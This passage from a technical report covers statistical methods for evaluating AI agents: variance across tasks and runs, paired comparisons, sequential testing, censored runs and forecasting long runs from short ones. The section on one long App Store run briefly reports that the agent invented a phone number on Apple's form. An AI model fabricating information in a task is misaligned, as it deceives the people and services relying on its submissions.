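A wide interval, like the one for Opus 5.0's gain from longer thinking, can come from too few tasks, too few runs of each task, or both. Adding tasks reduces both kinds of uncertainty, but repeating the same tasks reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs.

### Two sources of uncertainty

An agent succeeds more often on some tasks than on others, and it doesn't always get the same result when it repeats a task. Let p be its chance of success on a particular task. The between-task variance, σ_b², measures how much p differs from one task to the next. The within-task variance, σ_w², is the average of p × (1 − p), and measures how unpredictable single runs are. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

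(σ_b² + σ_w² / K) / n.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. Miller (2024) derives the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by treating a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger population of similar tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on average, with a between-task variance of 0.1225 and a within-task variance of 0.1275. (On pass-or-fail tasks, the two always add up to the mean success rate times the mean failure rate, here 0.25.)

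| Design | Total runs | Standard error for similar tasks (points) | Standard error for these tasks only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | 50 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 50 tasks, five runs each | 250 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 250 tasks, one run each | 250 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

If a result is meant to apply to similar tasks beyond those tested, 200 extra runs reduce the error much more when used on new tasks than on repeats of the original 50. Even unlimited runs on those 50 tasks would leave an error of 4.9 points.

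### Which tasks is the claim about?

The last column leaves out the between-task variance because it doesn't estimate how the agent would do on other tasks. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on a fixed set of tasks "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar tasks "generalized accuracy".

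Benchmark accuracy is enough for finding out how many of a company's 50 recurring jobs an agent can do, or whether it can complete one particular task, such as The Last Ones. A claim that an agent is good at software engineering, or that its time horizon is four hours, requires generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models can differ clearly on a benchmark without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

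A common mistake is to treat all 250 runs in the second design as independent. That gives a standard error of 3.2 points, which is too small if the result is meant to cover similar tasks and too large if it covers only these tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, where 16 models each tried 99 short programming problems five times. Intervals that treated all runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and twice as wide for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

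Evaluators choose tasks that they can build and grade, so the larger population those tasks are meant to represent is partly hypothetical. Even a correct confidence interval covers only tasks chosen in much the same way, and it can't show how an agent would do on work that nobody knows how to grade.

### When tasks are expensive

If tasks already exist and only runs cost money, the evaluator should run every task once before repeating any. Building new tasks changes this. If a task costs c_task to build and each run costs c_run, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

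K = √(σ_w² × c_task / (σ_b² × c_run))

runs per task, as Zhou and colleagues explain. In the example, this is 1.02 × √(c_task / c_run). The next table gives the best plan for a budget of $100,000 if each task costs $2,000 to build.

| Cost of a run | Best number of runs per task | Tasks | Standard error (points) | Standard error with one run per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10 | 45 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
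| $200 | 3 | 38 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| $2,000 | 1 | 25 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The exact number of repeats matters much less than the cost of a run. At $20 a run, five runs per task would give an error of 5.6 points instead of 5.5. At $2,000 a run, the whole budget covers 25 tasks, and the 95% interval is about 20 points either way. Long tasks also tend to be expensive to build (EdgeBench's experts spent an average of 57 hours on each), so benchmarks of day-long work often have only a few dozen.

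The formula needs the two variances, which an evaluator can't separate with only one run per task. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three. The within-task variance is then the average over tasks of

K / (K − 1) × p̂ × (1 − p̂),

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded on a task. Subtracting σ_w² / K from the variance of the p̂ values gives the between-task variance.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

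The largest measurement for agents comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real code repositories. They ran each model in two harnesses and at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word). They repeated the whole benchmark ten times for each of the 12 combinations, for a total of 60,000 runs.

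The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points. With that much variation, an evaluator would need to run the benchmark nine times with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 times for a 1-point improvement. Many published improvements of two or three points come from a single run, so some of them are probably due to chance.

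These figures also show how much of the variance comes from repeated runs of the same task. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Its total variance was 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226, and the within-task part was about 500 × 0.015² = 0.113, or half, which is close to the split in the earlier example. For Devstral-2 in the other harness, the within-task share was only about a quarter. Even with unlimited repeats, DeepSWE-preview's score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points as an estimate of its performance on similar tasks. The recommended numbers of passes don't account for this error.

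Results on short programming problems are more predictable. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs, and unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's interval by only 14%.

Results on harder agent tasks can be much less predictable. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran each question in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, 64 times with both GPT-4o and GPT-5. On the hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly, and about 70% of the variance in its results came from differences between runs of the same question. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly, and about 37% of its variance came from those differences.

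Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the share of variance between tasks also rises. This is a poor rule on its own. An agent that solved every task 95% of the time would have no between-task variance, but would be far better than one that always solved half the tasks and always failed the rest.

There is less evidence about runs that last many hours. Bjarnason and colleagues expect them to vary more, because small early differences have longer to grow. In their data, two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. In one case, two runs had the same first 93 tokens. The agent then looked in a single file in one run and searched the whole directory in the other, and it fixed the bug only in the second run.

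Results can also vary widely between runs on longer tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's scores on the same task ranged from zero to 68% of the available points, although the software started in an identical state each time. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports large differences between runs on 36 long AI research tasks. *ASIWorld* (2026) gives agents seven hours in a survival game, where an agent that builds an elaborate shelter has less time to explore dungeons. Its results come from single runs, so they can't show whether an agent usually prefers an activity or just happened to choose it in that run.

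Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero left about as much variation between runs, partly because model servers don't perform every calculation in the same order. A temperature of zero can also change the agent's abilities. In one harness, it cut DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises evaluators to leave the temperature alone unless they want to study the model at the new setting.

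Variation between runs also matters to users, who may need an agent to work every time. NIST sought comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from Princeton, argues from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate goal alongside accuracy.

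### When tasks are related

The variance formula assumes that tasks are independent. Ten tasks based on the same program are not, because an agent that misunderstands the program may fail all ten. If tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × r.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, or about 2.9 per family. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance would nearly double, and the 228 tasks would be worth about 117 independent ones. (The correlation is made up for illustration, and families of unequal size would reduce the number further.)

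Clustered standard errors account for correlations within groups of related tasks. Miller found that they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Resampling whole task families instead of single tasks, as METR does, gives a similar correction. Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster, so pooling them as if they were independent gives the wrong confidence interval.

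### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

A comparison between two agents can be much more precise than either agent's own score, because agents tend to do badly on the same tasks. The evaluator subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each task, then analyzes the differences. If an unusually hard task lowers both scores, most of its effect cancels out.

Suppose two agents each have the variances in the earlier example, and their chances of success on the 50 tasks have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then:

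| Runs per agent on each task | Without pairing (points) | With pairing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 4.5 |

Pairing makes repeated runs more valuable because it removes much of the uncertainty due to tasks but none of the randomness within runs. When tasks cost money to build, the best number of runs per agent rises from 1.02 √(c_task / c_run) to about 1.6 √(c_task / c_run).

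Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, after pairing their scores question by question, randomness between runs usually exceeded the uncertainty from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs could detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing the scores and averaging over many runs lowered that threshold to 2 to 4 points.

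Miller also gives a formula for planning a comparison. If V is the variance of the difference on a single task, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, with a 5% risk of a false positive, needs

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

tasks. For the two agents in the example, V is 0.304 with one run each and 0.1 with five.

| True difference | Tasks needed with one run per agent | Tasks needed with five runs per agent |
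|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 239 | 79 |
| 5 points | 955 | 314 |

Few benchmarks of long tasks are that large. OWE-Bench has 26 tasks and EdgeBench has 134, though both give partial credit, and partial-credit scores usually vary less than pass-or-fail scores. With 50 pass-or-fail tasks and five runs per agent, an evaluator could reliably detect only differences of about 12.5 points or more.

Replaying old results can make a small benchmark look more reliable than it is. An evaluator might repeatedly draw 40 tasks at random from 200 finished ones and find that most draws would have led to the same decision as the full set. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that such a replay applies only to the completed results and does not estimate performance on future tasks.

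### Borrowing information from other tasks

If an agent succeeds in all five runs of a task, its true success rate there is probably a little below 100%. A hierarchical model takes this into account by combining the result on each task with results on the others. In its simplest form, the estimate for a task is

w × (task average) + (1 − w) × (overall average), with w = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w² / K).

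A task's estimate depends more on the results of the other tasks when the task has fewer runs. In the example, w is 0.83 with five runs, so a task that succeeds in all five has an estimated success rate of 91%. With one run, w is 0.49, and a task that succeeds has an estimate of 74%.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built a software package for such models, described in *HiBayES* (2025). It can include several levels at once, such as runs within tasks, tasks within subject areas, and subject areas within AI models. They designed it for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, where standard tests based on a normal distribution become unreliable.

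The choice of statistical model also affects what an average means. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. Pooling all the questions gives 78%, which is close to the reasoning score mostly because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate is about midway between the two scores, with a wide interval. It is better for someone who cares equally about both subjects, but not for someone whose work has the same mix of questions as the benchmark.

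With little data, the result can also depend heavily on the evaluator's starting assumptions. Luettgau and colleagues argue that stating these assumptions openly lets others challenge them. Their rule for calling two models equivalent is less convincing. It requires one model's interval to lie entirely inside the other's, but an interval from a handful of runs could be wide enough to contain almost any other.

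Keller and colleagues tested related statistical models on results from 22 language models and three question benchmarks. These usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but required more assumptions. The benefit for agents may be modest. *HSPR* (2026) estimates software agents' benchmark scores from a selection of tasks, and its average error was 1.66 points with a hierarchy and 1.81 without one. The interval for the difference included zero. No statistical model can make up for missing kinds of task, so a benchmark with only two day-long tasks will still provide little evidence about performance on a third.

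### Stopping when the result looks good

All these calculations assume that the evaluator fixed the number of tasks and runs in advance. Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once one agent is clearly ahead makes a false difference more likely. Chance will often put one of two equal agents ahead for a while, and an evaluator who keeps checking is likely to see that lead and stop. Evaluators may be tempted to do this when each run costs hundreds of dollars.

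*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 experiments, each with 200 tosses of a fair coin. Testing for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, and stopping at the first significant result, raised the false-positive rate from the intended 5% to 16.5%. A test designed for repeated checking kept it at 3.1%.

Such tests use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as a gambler's winnings from betting against the idea that there is no difference. Suppose a new agent and an old one try the same tasks in random order, and the evaluator counts only the tasks that exactly one of them solves. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on the new agent. Each win for the new agent multiplies the money by 1.4, and each loss multiplies it by 0.6. If the agents are equally good, these factors average 1, so the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

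The evaluator can therefore check after every task and stop at $20. Twelve wins and two losses would be enough, because

1.4¹² × 0.6² = 20.4.

A test planned from the start for exactly 14 such tasks would have needed only 11 wins. Allowing the test to stop at any time raises the requirement by one win.

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that this example is a version of a sequential test developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to audits in which the auditor chooses each new test after seeing earlier results. The guarantee holds even if the evaluator stops because the money ran out, but it requires the bets to use independent results. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) therefore bets on whole blocks of related results. For agents, a block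 could be a family of tasks with all its repeated runs.

An evaluator who wants a precise estimate rather than a winner can stop when the interval around the score narrows to a width chosen in advance, as *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends. This is much safer than stopping when one agent leads, but it can still bias scores on pass-or-fail tasks. Intervals are narrower for scores near 0% or 100%, so testing ends sooner when early results happen to be extreme.

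### Choosing the budget afterwards

In OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra led at one-sixteenth of the time limit and Claude Fable 5.2 led at the full limit. An evaluator who chose the limit after seeing the scores could have declared either model the winner. The same problem arises with the harness, the number of submissions and the rule for which submission counts.

Defensible choices about how to run an experiment can together lead to opposite conclusions. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number influences a model's estimates. Depending on the version, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative.

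Vaccaro recommends publishing the plan before collecting data. For a test of agents, the plan should name the exact model version, the prompt, the token and time limits, the number of retries, the main outcome and the rules for excluding runs. It should also describe any pilot runs, since they may have influenced these choices. The evaluator can still try other budgets afterwards but should label those results exploratory. An evaluator who plans to publish the whole capability curve doesn't have to choose one budget, as long as they don't then single out the most favorable point.

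Her argument is mainly about psychology-style experiments, where another version costs pennies. Trying thousands of versions is harder when each run costs $250. But samples of long runs are also small, so a few arbitrary decisions about which runs to count can change the result substantially.

### Rerunning the crashes

Rerunning a task after a server failure may seem fair, but it can inflate an agent's score because evaluators tend to look for technical excuses only when an agent fails. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and the evaluator blames ten of the 60 failures on infrastructure and reruns them. If the agent caused those crashes, for instance by using up the machine's memory, and four of the new runs succeed, the score rises to 44% only because the agent got ten extra tries.

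Leaving out crashed runs can also bias the result toward short tasks, because a 20-hour run is more likely to hit a server fault than a 20-minute one. Mustahsan and colleagues counted every timeout and unrecoverable error as a wrong answer because a user would experience it as one. That makes sense for measuring a deployed product but may understate what the agent can do.

Before the first run, an evaluator should decide which errors count as infrastructure failures, preferably using error codes that someone can check without seeing the score. The rule should apply equally to every agent and to both successful and failed runs. Reporting the possible range of success rates also helps. If ten of the 60 failures in 100 runs were crashes, the success rate without the crashes would have been 40% if all ten runs had failed anyway and 50% if all ten had succeeded.

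### What can one very long run prove?

Some tasks are too expensive to repeat. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) discusses tests in which an agent does one long, realistic job and people study closely how it went. In one earlier example, agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler at a cost of about $20,000.

For their own test, Kapoor and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and most of the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

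People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of its login details. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on infrastructure was a judgment call.

A single success proves that the agent can do the task under those conditions and with that much help, but it gives very little information about how often the agent would succeed. An agent with a true success rate of only 5% would still succeed one time in 20, so a single success can't rule out a rate that low at the usual 95% confidence level. A single failure is equally weak evidence about the rate, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time also fails one time in 20. Nor does a failure prove that the agent can't do the task.

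This also depends on how many attempts went unreported. If 20 groups each try a job that an agent completes 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and that group is the most likely to publish. Its result would show that the agent can do the job but would badly mislead readers about the agent's reliability. Evaluators should therefore report every full attempt and any practice runs. Kapoor and colleagues did two practice runs, both of which stopped before submitting an app to Apple.

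The record of a long run can reveal much that a pass-or-fail score leaves out. For example, the app's logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form and had found a cheaper way to check for a reply, which cut its costs from $35 an hour to $3. But the hundreds of decisions within one run are not independent observations, because an early choice can affect all the later ones.

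Kapoor and colleagues don't recommend using such tests to rank agents, since two runs by the same agent could differ more than runs by two different agents. They see the tests as an early warning of what agents may soon do routinely. For that purpose, one well-documented success can be enough to justify preparing. They told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it.

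## Can short runs predict what longer runs would show?

Short runs can help predict average results over many tasks, but so far they have poorly predicted how a single run will end or whether an agent will ever solve a task it has not yet solved. A good forecast would save a lot of money, since five runs of 50 million tokens on each of 100 tasks could use 25 billion tokens for one model.

### What a cut-off run shows

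Counting a cut-off (censored) run as a failure gives the right success rate at that run's cap, but not necessarily at a larger one. Suppose an agent makes five runs at a task. Three succeed, after 0.4, 0.8 and 3 million tokens. The evaluator cuts off the other two at 1 million and 5 million, perhaps because they belong to batches with different caps. Counting both as failures gives a success rate of 60% by 3 million tokens, but this assumes that the run cut off at 1 million would not have succeeded by 3 million.

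The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard tool in medical research for patients who leave a study early, counts each run only for as long as it lasted. At each success, it multiplies the share of runs that have not yet succeeded by

1 − d / n,

where n is the number of runs still working just before that point and d is the number that succeed there.

| Tokens | Runs still working | Event | Share not yet successful |
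|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 5 | Success | 4/5 = 80% |
| 0.8 million | 4 | Success | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 1 million | 3 | Cut-off | 60% |
| 3 million | 2 | Success | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 5 million | 1 | Cut-off | 30% |

The estimated success rate by 3 million tokens is therefore 70%. In effect, the estimate shifts the weight of the run cut off at 1 million tokens to the two runs that lasted longer, one of which succeeded.

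*Too much information* (2022) uses this estimate for logic-solving programs that the researchers stopped early, and notes that it equals the plain count when no run is cut off. If every run has the same cap, the two also agree below that cap, so the method adds nothing there. It also cannot estimate success at budgets beyond the longest run.

When runs have different caps, it helps to distinguish those that were cut off from those that failed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which covers the government institutes' tests of Models E and F, pooled runs with caps of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens to simulate other limits. In such a pool, a plain count at 4 million tokens would treat every run cut off at 2.5 million as a failure, although nobody knows what those runs would have done with another 1.5 million.

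### When the agent gives up

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that a run cut off at 1 million tokens had the same prospects as the runs that continued. Statisticians call this non-informative censoring. A cap that the evaluator sets in advance usually meets this condition, but an agent's decision to give up does not, since the agent may have stopped because it was stuck.

The true figure for these five runs is 60% if the run that ended at 1 million tokens would never have succeeded, and 80% if it would have succeeded by 3 million. Without the assumption, the data support only a range of 60% to 80%. According to *Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis* (2020), no statistical test can prove or rule out the assumption, so an evaluator has to record why each run ended.

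On TerminalBench without feedback, only about a third of the runs by McFadyen and colleagues used up their token budget, so only those could have continued with a larger one. To predict the score under a higher cap in the same harness, an evaluator should count the unsuccessful runs that ended early as failures at every budget, since the agents would probably have quit anyway. Treating those runs as if the cap had stopped them would make the forecast too high.

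*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that, over 312 runs of coding agents, those that used more compute tended to score higher. The rank correlation was 0.55, even when comparing only runs by the same agent and model. Some of that link may again come from agents continuing when their search is going well. But a short run didn't necessarily mean the agent had given up, since all 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still carried out all 40 of their counted experiments, using methods that needed less compute.

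An evaluator can estimate what longer runs would show by saving the state of each unfinished run and later resuming a few of them. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) studies a medical version of the problem, in which a researcher pays to follow selected patients for several more years. If an evaluator resumes 10 of 60 cut-off runs and 3 succeed under a larger cap, then about 18 of the 60 would probably succeed under that cap. The 10 have to be a random sample, because resuming only the most promising runs would make the estimate too high.

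### Steep task curves, smooth totals

A forecast must also predict how success will rise with budget. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues studied this on two agent evaluations in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. The overall success rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the token budget, but the curve for each individual task was closer to a fairly steep S, with little chance of success below some budget and a high chance not far above it.

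To see how steep curves can add up to a straight line, take four made-up tasks on which an agent succeeds half the time with 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 million tokens. If m is this halfway budget, let the chance of success with t tokens be

1 / (1 + (m / t)³).

| Budget (tokens) | Task A (m = 0.5 million) | Task B (m = 2 million) | Task C (m = 8 million) | Task D (m = 32 million) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
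| 1 million | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 million | 98% | 50% | 2% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 4 million | 100% | 89% | 11% | 0% | 50% |
| 8 million | 100% | 98% | 50% | 2% | 62.5% |
| 16 million | 100% | 100% | 89% | 11% | 75% |

No single task improves at a steady rate, but every doubling adds 12.5 points to the average because the next task starts to improve as the previous one nears 100%. AISI gives much the same explanation for its own smooth cyber curves, with each larger budget bringing more tasks within reach.

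The straight line therefore depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. Without task C, the average would rise only from 63% to 70% between 4 and 16 million tokens, then climb to 96% at 64 million. An evaluator who stopped at 16 million might report a plateau. Extending the line to a larger budget assumes that the benchmark has as many tasks that need that budget as it has tasks that need smaller ones.

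### Why one task's curve is steep

Jorgensen and colleagues model progress on a task as a random walk, in which each step may bring the agent closer to a solution or take it further away. A simple version of this model shows why success tends to arrive within a narrow range of budgets.

Suppose the agent has to get 100 steps ahead of where it started. Each step goes forward with probability 0.6 and back with probability 0.4, so the agent gains 0.2 steps on average and needs about 500 steps to finish. Good and bad luck mostly cancel over a run that long, and about two-thirds of runs finish after 390 to 610 steps. If success depended instead on one lucky guess that was equally likely at every step and took 500 steps on average, the middle two-thirds of runs would finish after about 90 to 900 steps.

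Jorgensen and colleagues distinguish serial scaling, which extends a single run, from parallel scaling, which repeats fresh attempts. Repeated fresh attempts resemble lucky guesses. Within one long run, the budget needed for success varies little on a logarithmic scale, so a small increase in budget can turn failure on a task into success.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) found a similar shape in tests that capped how much text a model could write while reasoning. An S-curve predicted held-out results better than a power law that rises quickly at first and then slows. In the paper's interpretation, the curve shows the chance that a solution fits under the cap, so its midpoint is the median solution length.

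*EdgeBench* covers much longer runs. As ByteDance Seed included more tasks in the average, scores followed a smooth S-curve more closely. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted each model's average score over the rest of a 12-hour run with a typical error below one point.

That forecast was easier than it sounds because it covered less than one doubling of the run time, and the published scores imply that the models gained only about two to four points in those hours. Repeating the score at 6.5 hours would have been close. The researchers also fitted the same kind of curve to runs of 28 and 72 hours, but they used the complete runs, so those fits don't show that the first few hours would have predicted the rest.

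### What can 20 short runs reveal?

Jorgensen and colleagues found that they could distinguish successive generations of models from a statistical fit to just 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens. Their full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens in total. The 20 short runs use at most 20 million tokens, less than a thousandth of that budget.

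Their fits are Bayesian, so they combine new results with earlier expectations. The four made-up tasks show how results from older models could make a few short runs informative. Suppose the table describes an older model, and a new one needs half as many tokens on every task. With 1 million tokens, the new model's success rate on task B would be 50% instead of 11%. Ten runs would typically produce five successes instead of one, enough to suggest a large improvement. Applying the same improvement to the other tasks would give a forecast of 87% at 16 million tokens, up from 75%.

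The weak point is the assumption that the same improvement applies to every task. Jorgensen and colleagues found that new models can do new tasks, and that it is hard to predict which ones. The random walk suggests a possible reason. If each step goes forward with probability 0.49, the agent has only about a 2% chance of ever getting 100 steps ahead. With a probability of 0.51, it will eventually get there, after 5,000 steps on average. A tiny improvement in each step can make a nearly impossible task solvable, though slowly, and a short run would show almost no difference.

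Telling two generations apart is easier than predicting how either will score at 50 million tokens. Even the ranking of two models can change with the budget, as it did on OWE-Bench.

### The cheapest runs say least about the hardest tasks

On task C, 100 runs of 1 million tokens would produce 0.2 successes on average. The most likely result is no successes, which wouldn't distinguish a task that needs 8 million tokens from one that needs 80 million or one the agent can never solve. Five runs of 16 million tokens would use fewer tokens in total and would usually produce four or five successes. Adding more short runs makes the estimate for easy tasks more precise but adds little information about hard ones.

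*SLDBench v2* (2026) found a related problem when agents used the results of smaller experiments to predict how large AI models would perform. When eight agent systems received all the available results, their median R² was between 0.72 and 0.75 (1 is a perfect prediction). When they had to choose experiments and pay for each one, it fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. The agents favoured cheap experiments, spending on average 8% to 44% of the cost of the full set. Some of the fall probably came from having less data, but the cheap experiments also left out conditions that the agents needed to predict how larger models would perform.

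### Extrapolating to more attempts

Evaluators can also forecast the results of more attempts, rather than longer ones. An evaluator might make 10 runs per task and want to estimate pass@1,000, because an attacker might be able to make that many attempts.

As *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) recounts, Brown and colleagues (2024) fitted such curves with an exponentiated power law, which has the form

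pass@k ≈ e^(−a × k^(−b)),

where a and b are positive constants. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explained why a power law can describe the total even though the chance of repeated failure on any one task falls exponentially. It happens when a benchmark has the right mix of tasks with very small chances of success. As with the token curves, the smooth total depends on how difficulty varies across tasks.

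It is hard to estimate how much success rates vary across tasks from only a few samples. One approach fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the tasks' success rates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an earlier fitting method, which sorted tasks into bins, gave estimates that were consistently too low.

A better fit doesn't remove the underlying problem. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* proves that n runs per task do not generally determine pass@k for any k above n, even with an unlimited number of tasks. A small example with two runs per task shows why:

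| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of the tasks | Half at 0%, half at 20% | 80% at 5%, 20% at 30% |
| Tasks with no success in two runs | 82% | 82% |
| Tasks with one success | 16% | 16% |
| Tasks with two successes | 2% | 2% |
| pass@10 | 45% | 52% |
| pass@100 | 50% | 99.5% |

If the agent tries each task only twice, adding more tasks cannot distinguish X from Y. Any method that gives a single forecast for pass@100 has to assume something about the tasks with no successes, for example that none of them is impossible. Such an assumption may be reasonable, but the evaluator should state it and show how the forecast changes without it.

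### Stopping hopeless runs early

An evaluator who could recognise a hopeless run after 10% of its budget could stop it and save the other 90%. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can recognise such runs from the curve of an agent's best score so far. They collected agent runs from public sources, including EdgeBench, and showed the models either the first 5% to 20% of a single run or the first 20% of all the runs of a task.

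Skill was measured by comparing each forecast's error with the error from repeating the last score. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than repeating the last score. The last column gives the result of a statistical method, which was a curve-fitting program for single runs and a calculation from ranked scores for groups.

| What was forecast | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Statistical method |
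|---|---|---|---|
| Later scores in one run | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Median score of a task's runs | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Best score of a task's runs | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

For single runs, none of them did better than assuming that nothing would change. Attempts to detect failing or stalled runs were no more successful, and both language models performed close to chance. A monitor that performs at chance and stops a fifth of the failing runs will also stop about a fifth of those that would have succeeded. This fits the replay results on AutoLab and FrontierSWE, where restarting stalled runs didn't help.

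Groups of runs were more informative than single runs. Given the first 20% of every run on each task, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the tasks by how much their median scores would still rise. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual order, compared with 0.63 when it was given eight runs per task and 0.42 when it was given two. An evaluator could use such a ranking to decide which tasks should get more runs, but not to decide whether to stop a particular run. Early progress did not predict the best score, which matters to anyone worried about what an agent might achieve on a lucky attempt.

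Some evaluators may still want to abort runs to save money. Successive halving, a common method for training runs, starts many runs, keeps the best half, gives them more budget and repeats. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) found that the performance trend this process produced differed from the true one, although a further statistical prediction brought it much closer. In an agent evaluation, only runs that looked good early would reach the large budgets, so their success rate would be higher than that of agents in general.

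Letting a random share of the flagged runs continue would correct for this and show roughly how many successes the rule prevents. If the rule flags 30 runs, and one of six chosen at random goes on to succeed, stopping all 30 would have prevented about five successes. With only six runs, that is a very rough estimate.

Evaluators can also save money by doing fewer full-length runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a tool that stops repeating a task or group of tasks once its estimated score is precise or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. Those benchmarks consist of questions, which are far shorter than day-long agent tasks, and the savings also depend on how many runs the evaluator had planned. Because a safety test may be meant to find a single rare success, optstop requires more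 data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

### How to test a forecast

AISI lists forecasting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods for it. A convincing test of such a method would use a model newer than any used to develop it. The evaluator would do the short runs, then publish a predicted success rate and uncertainty interval for each task at, say, 50 million tokens before starting the long runs. The long runs should start from scratch, and the agent should be told the larger limit, since some agents plan differently when they have more time.

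The forecast should have to beat two simple baselines, repeating the short-run score and extending the short-run trend on a logarithmic scale. Holding out whole families of tasks would prevent the method from doing well merely because it was fitted to near-copies of the test tasks. The evaluator should also report errors separately for tasks that the agent never solved in the short runs, because a method could predict the benchmark average well by being right about easy tasks while missing every task that the agent solves only in longer runs.

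Prediction intervals also need checking, to confirm that a 90% interval contains the result on about nine tasks in ten. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) develops upper bounds on the number of steps an agent will need, with coverage guarantees that account for runs that end before the agent succeeds. But a bound can hold for 90% of all tasks and still fail on most of the hardest tenth, so coverage on hard tasks needs to be checked separately.

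Finally, the test has to include runs that stop improving. Zhao and colleagues had to exclude runs that never improved after the cutoff from their skill scores, because the scores divide by the error from repeating the last value, which is zero for those runs. They examined those runs separately and found that GPT-5.6 Sol had predicted a gain in 81% of its forecasts and Claude Opus 5 in 85%.

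## When does a larger budget overstate capability?

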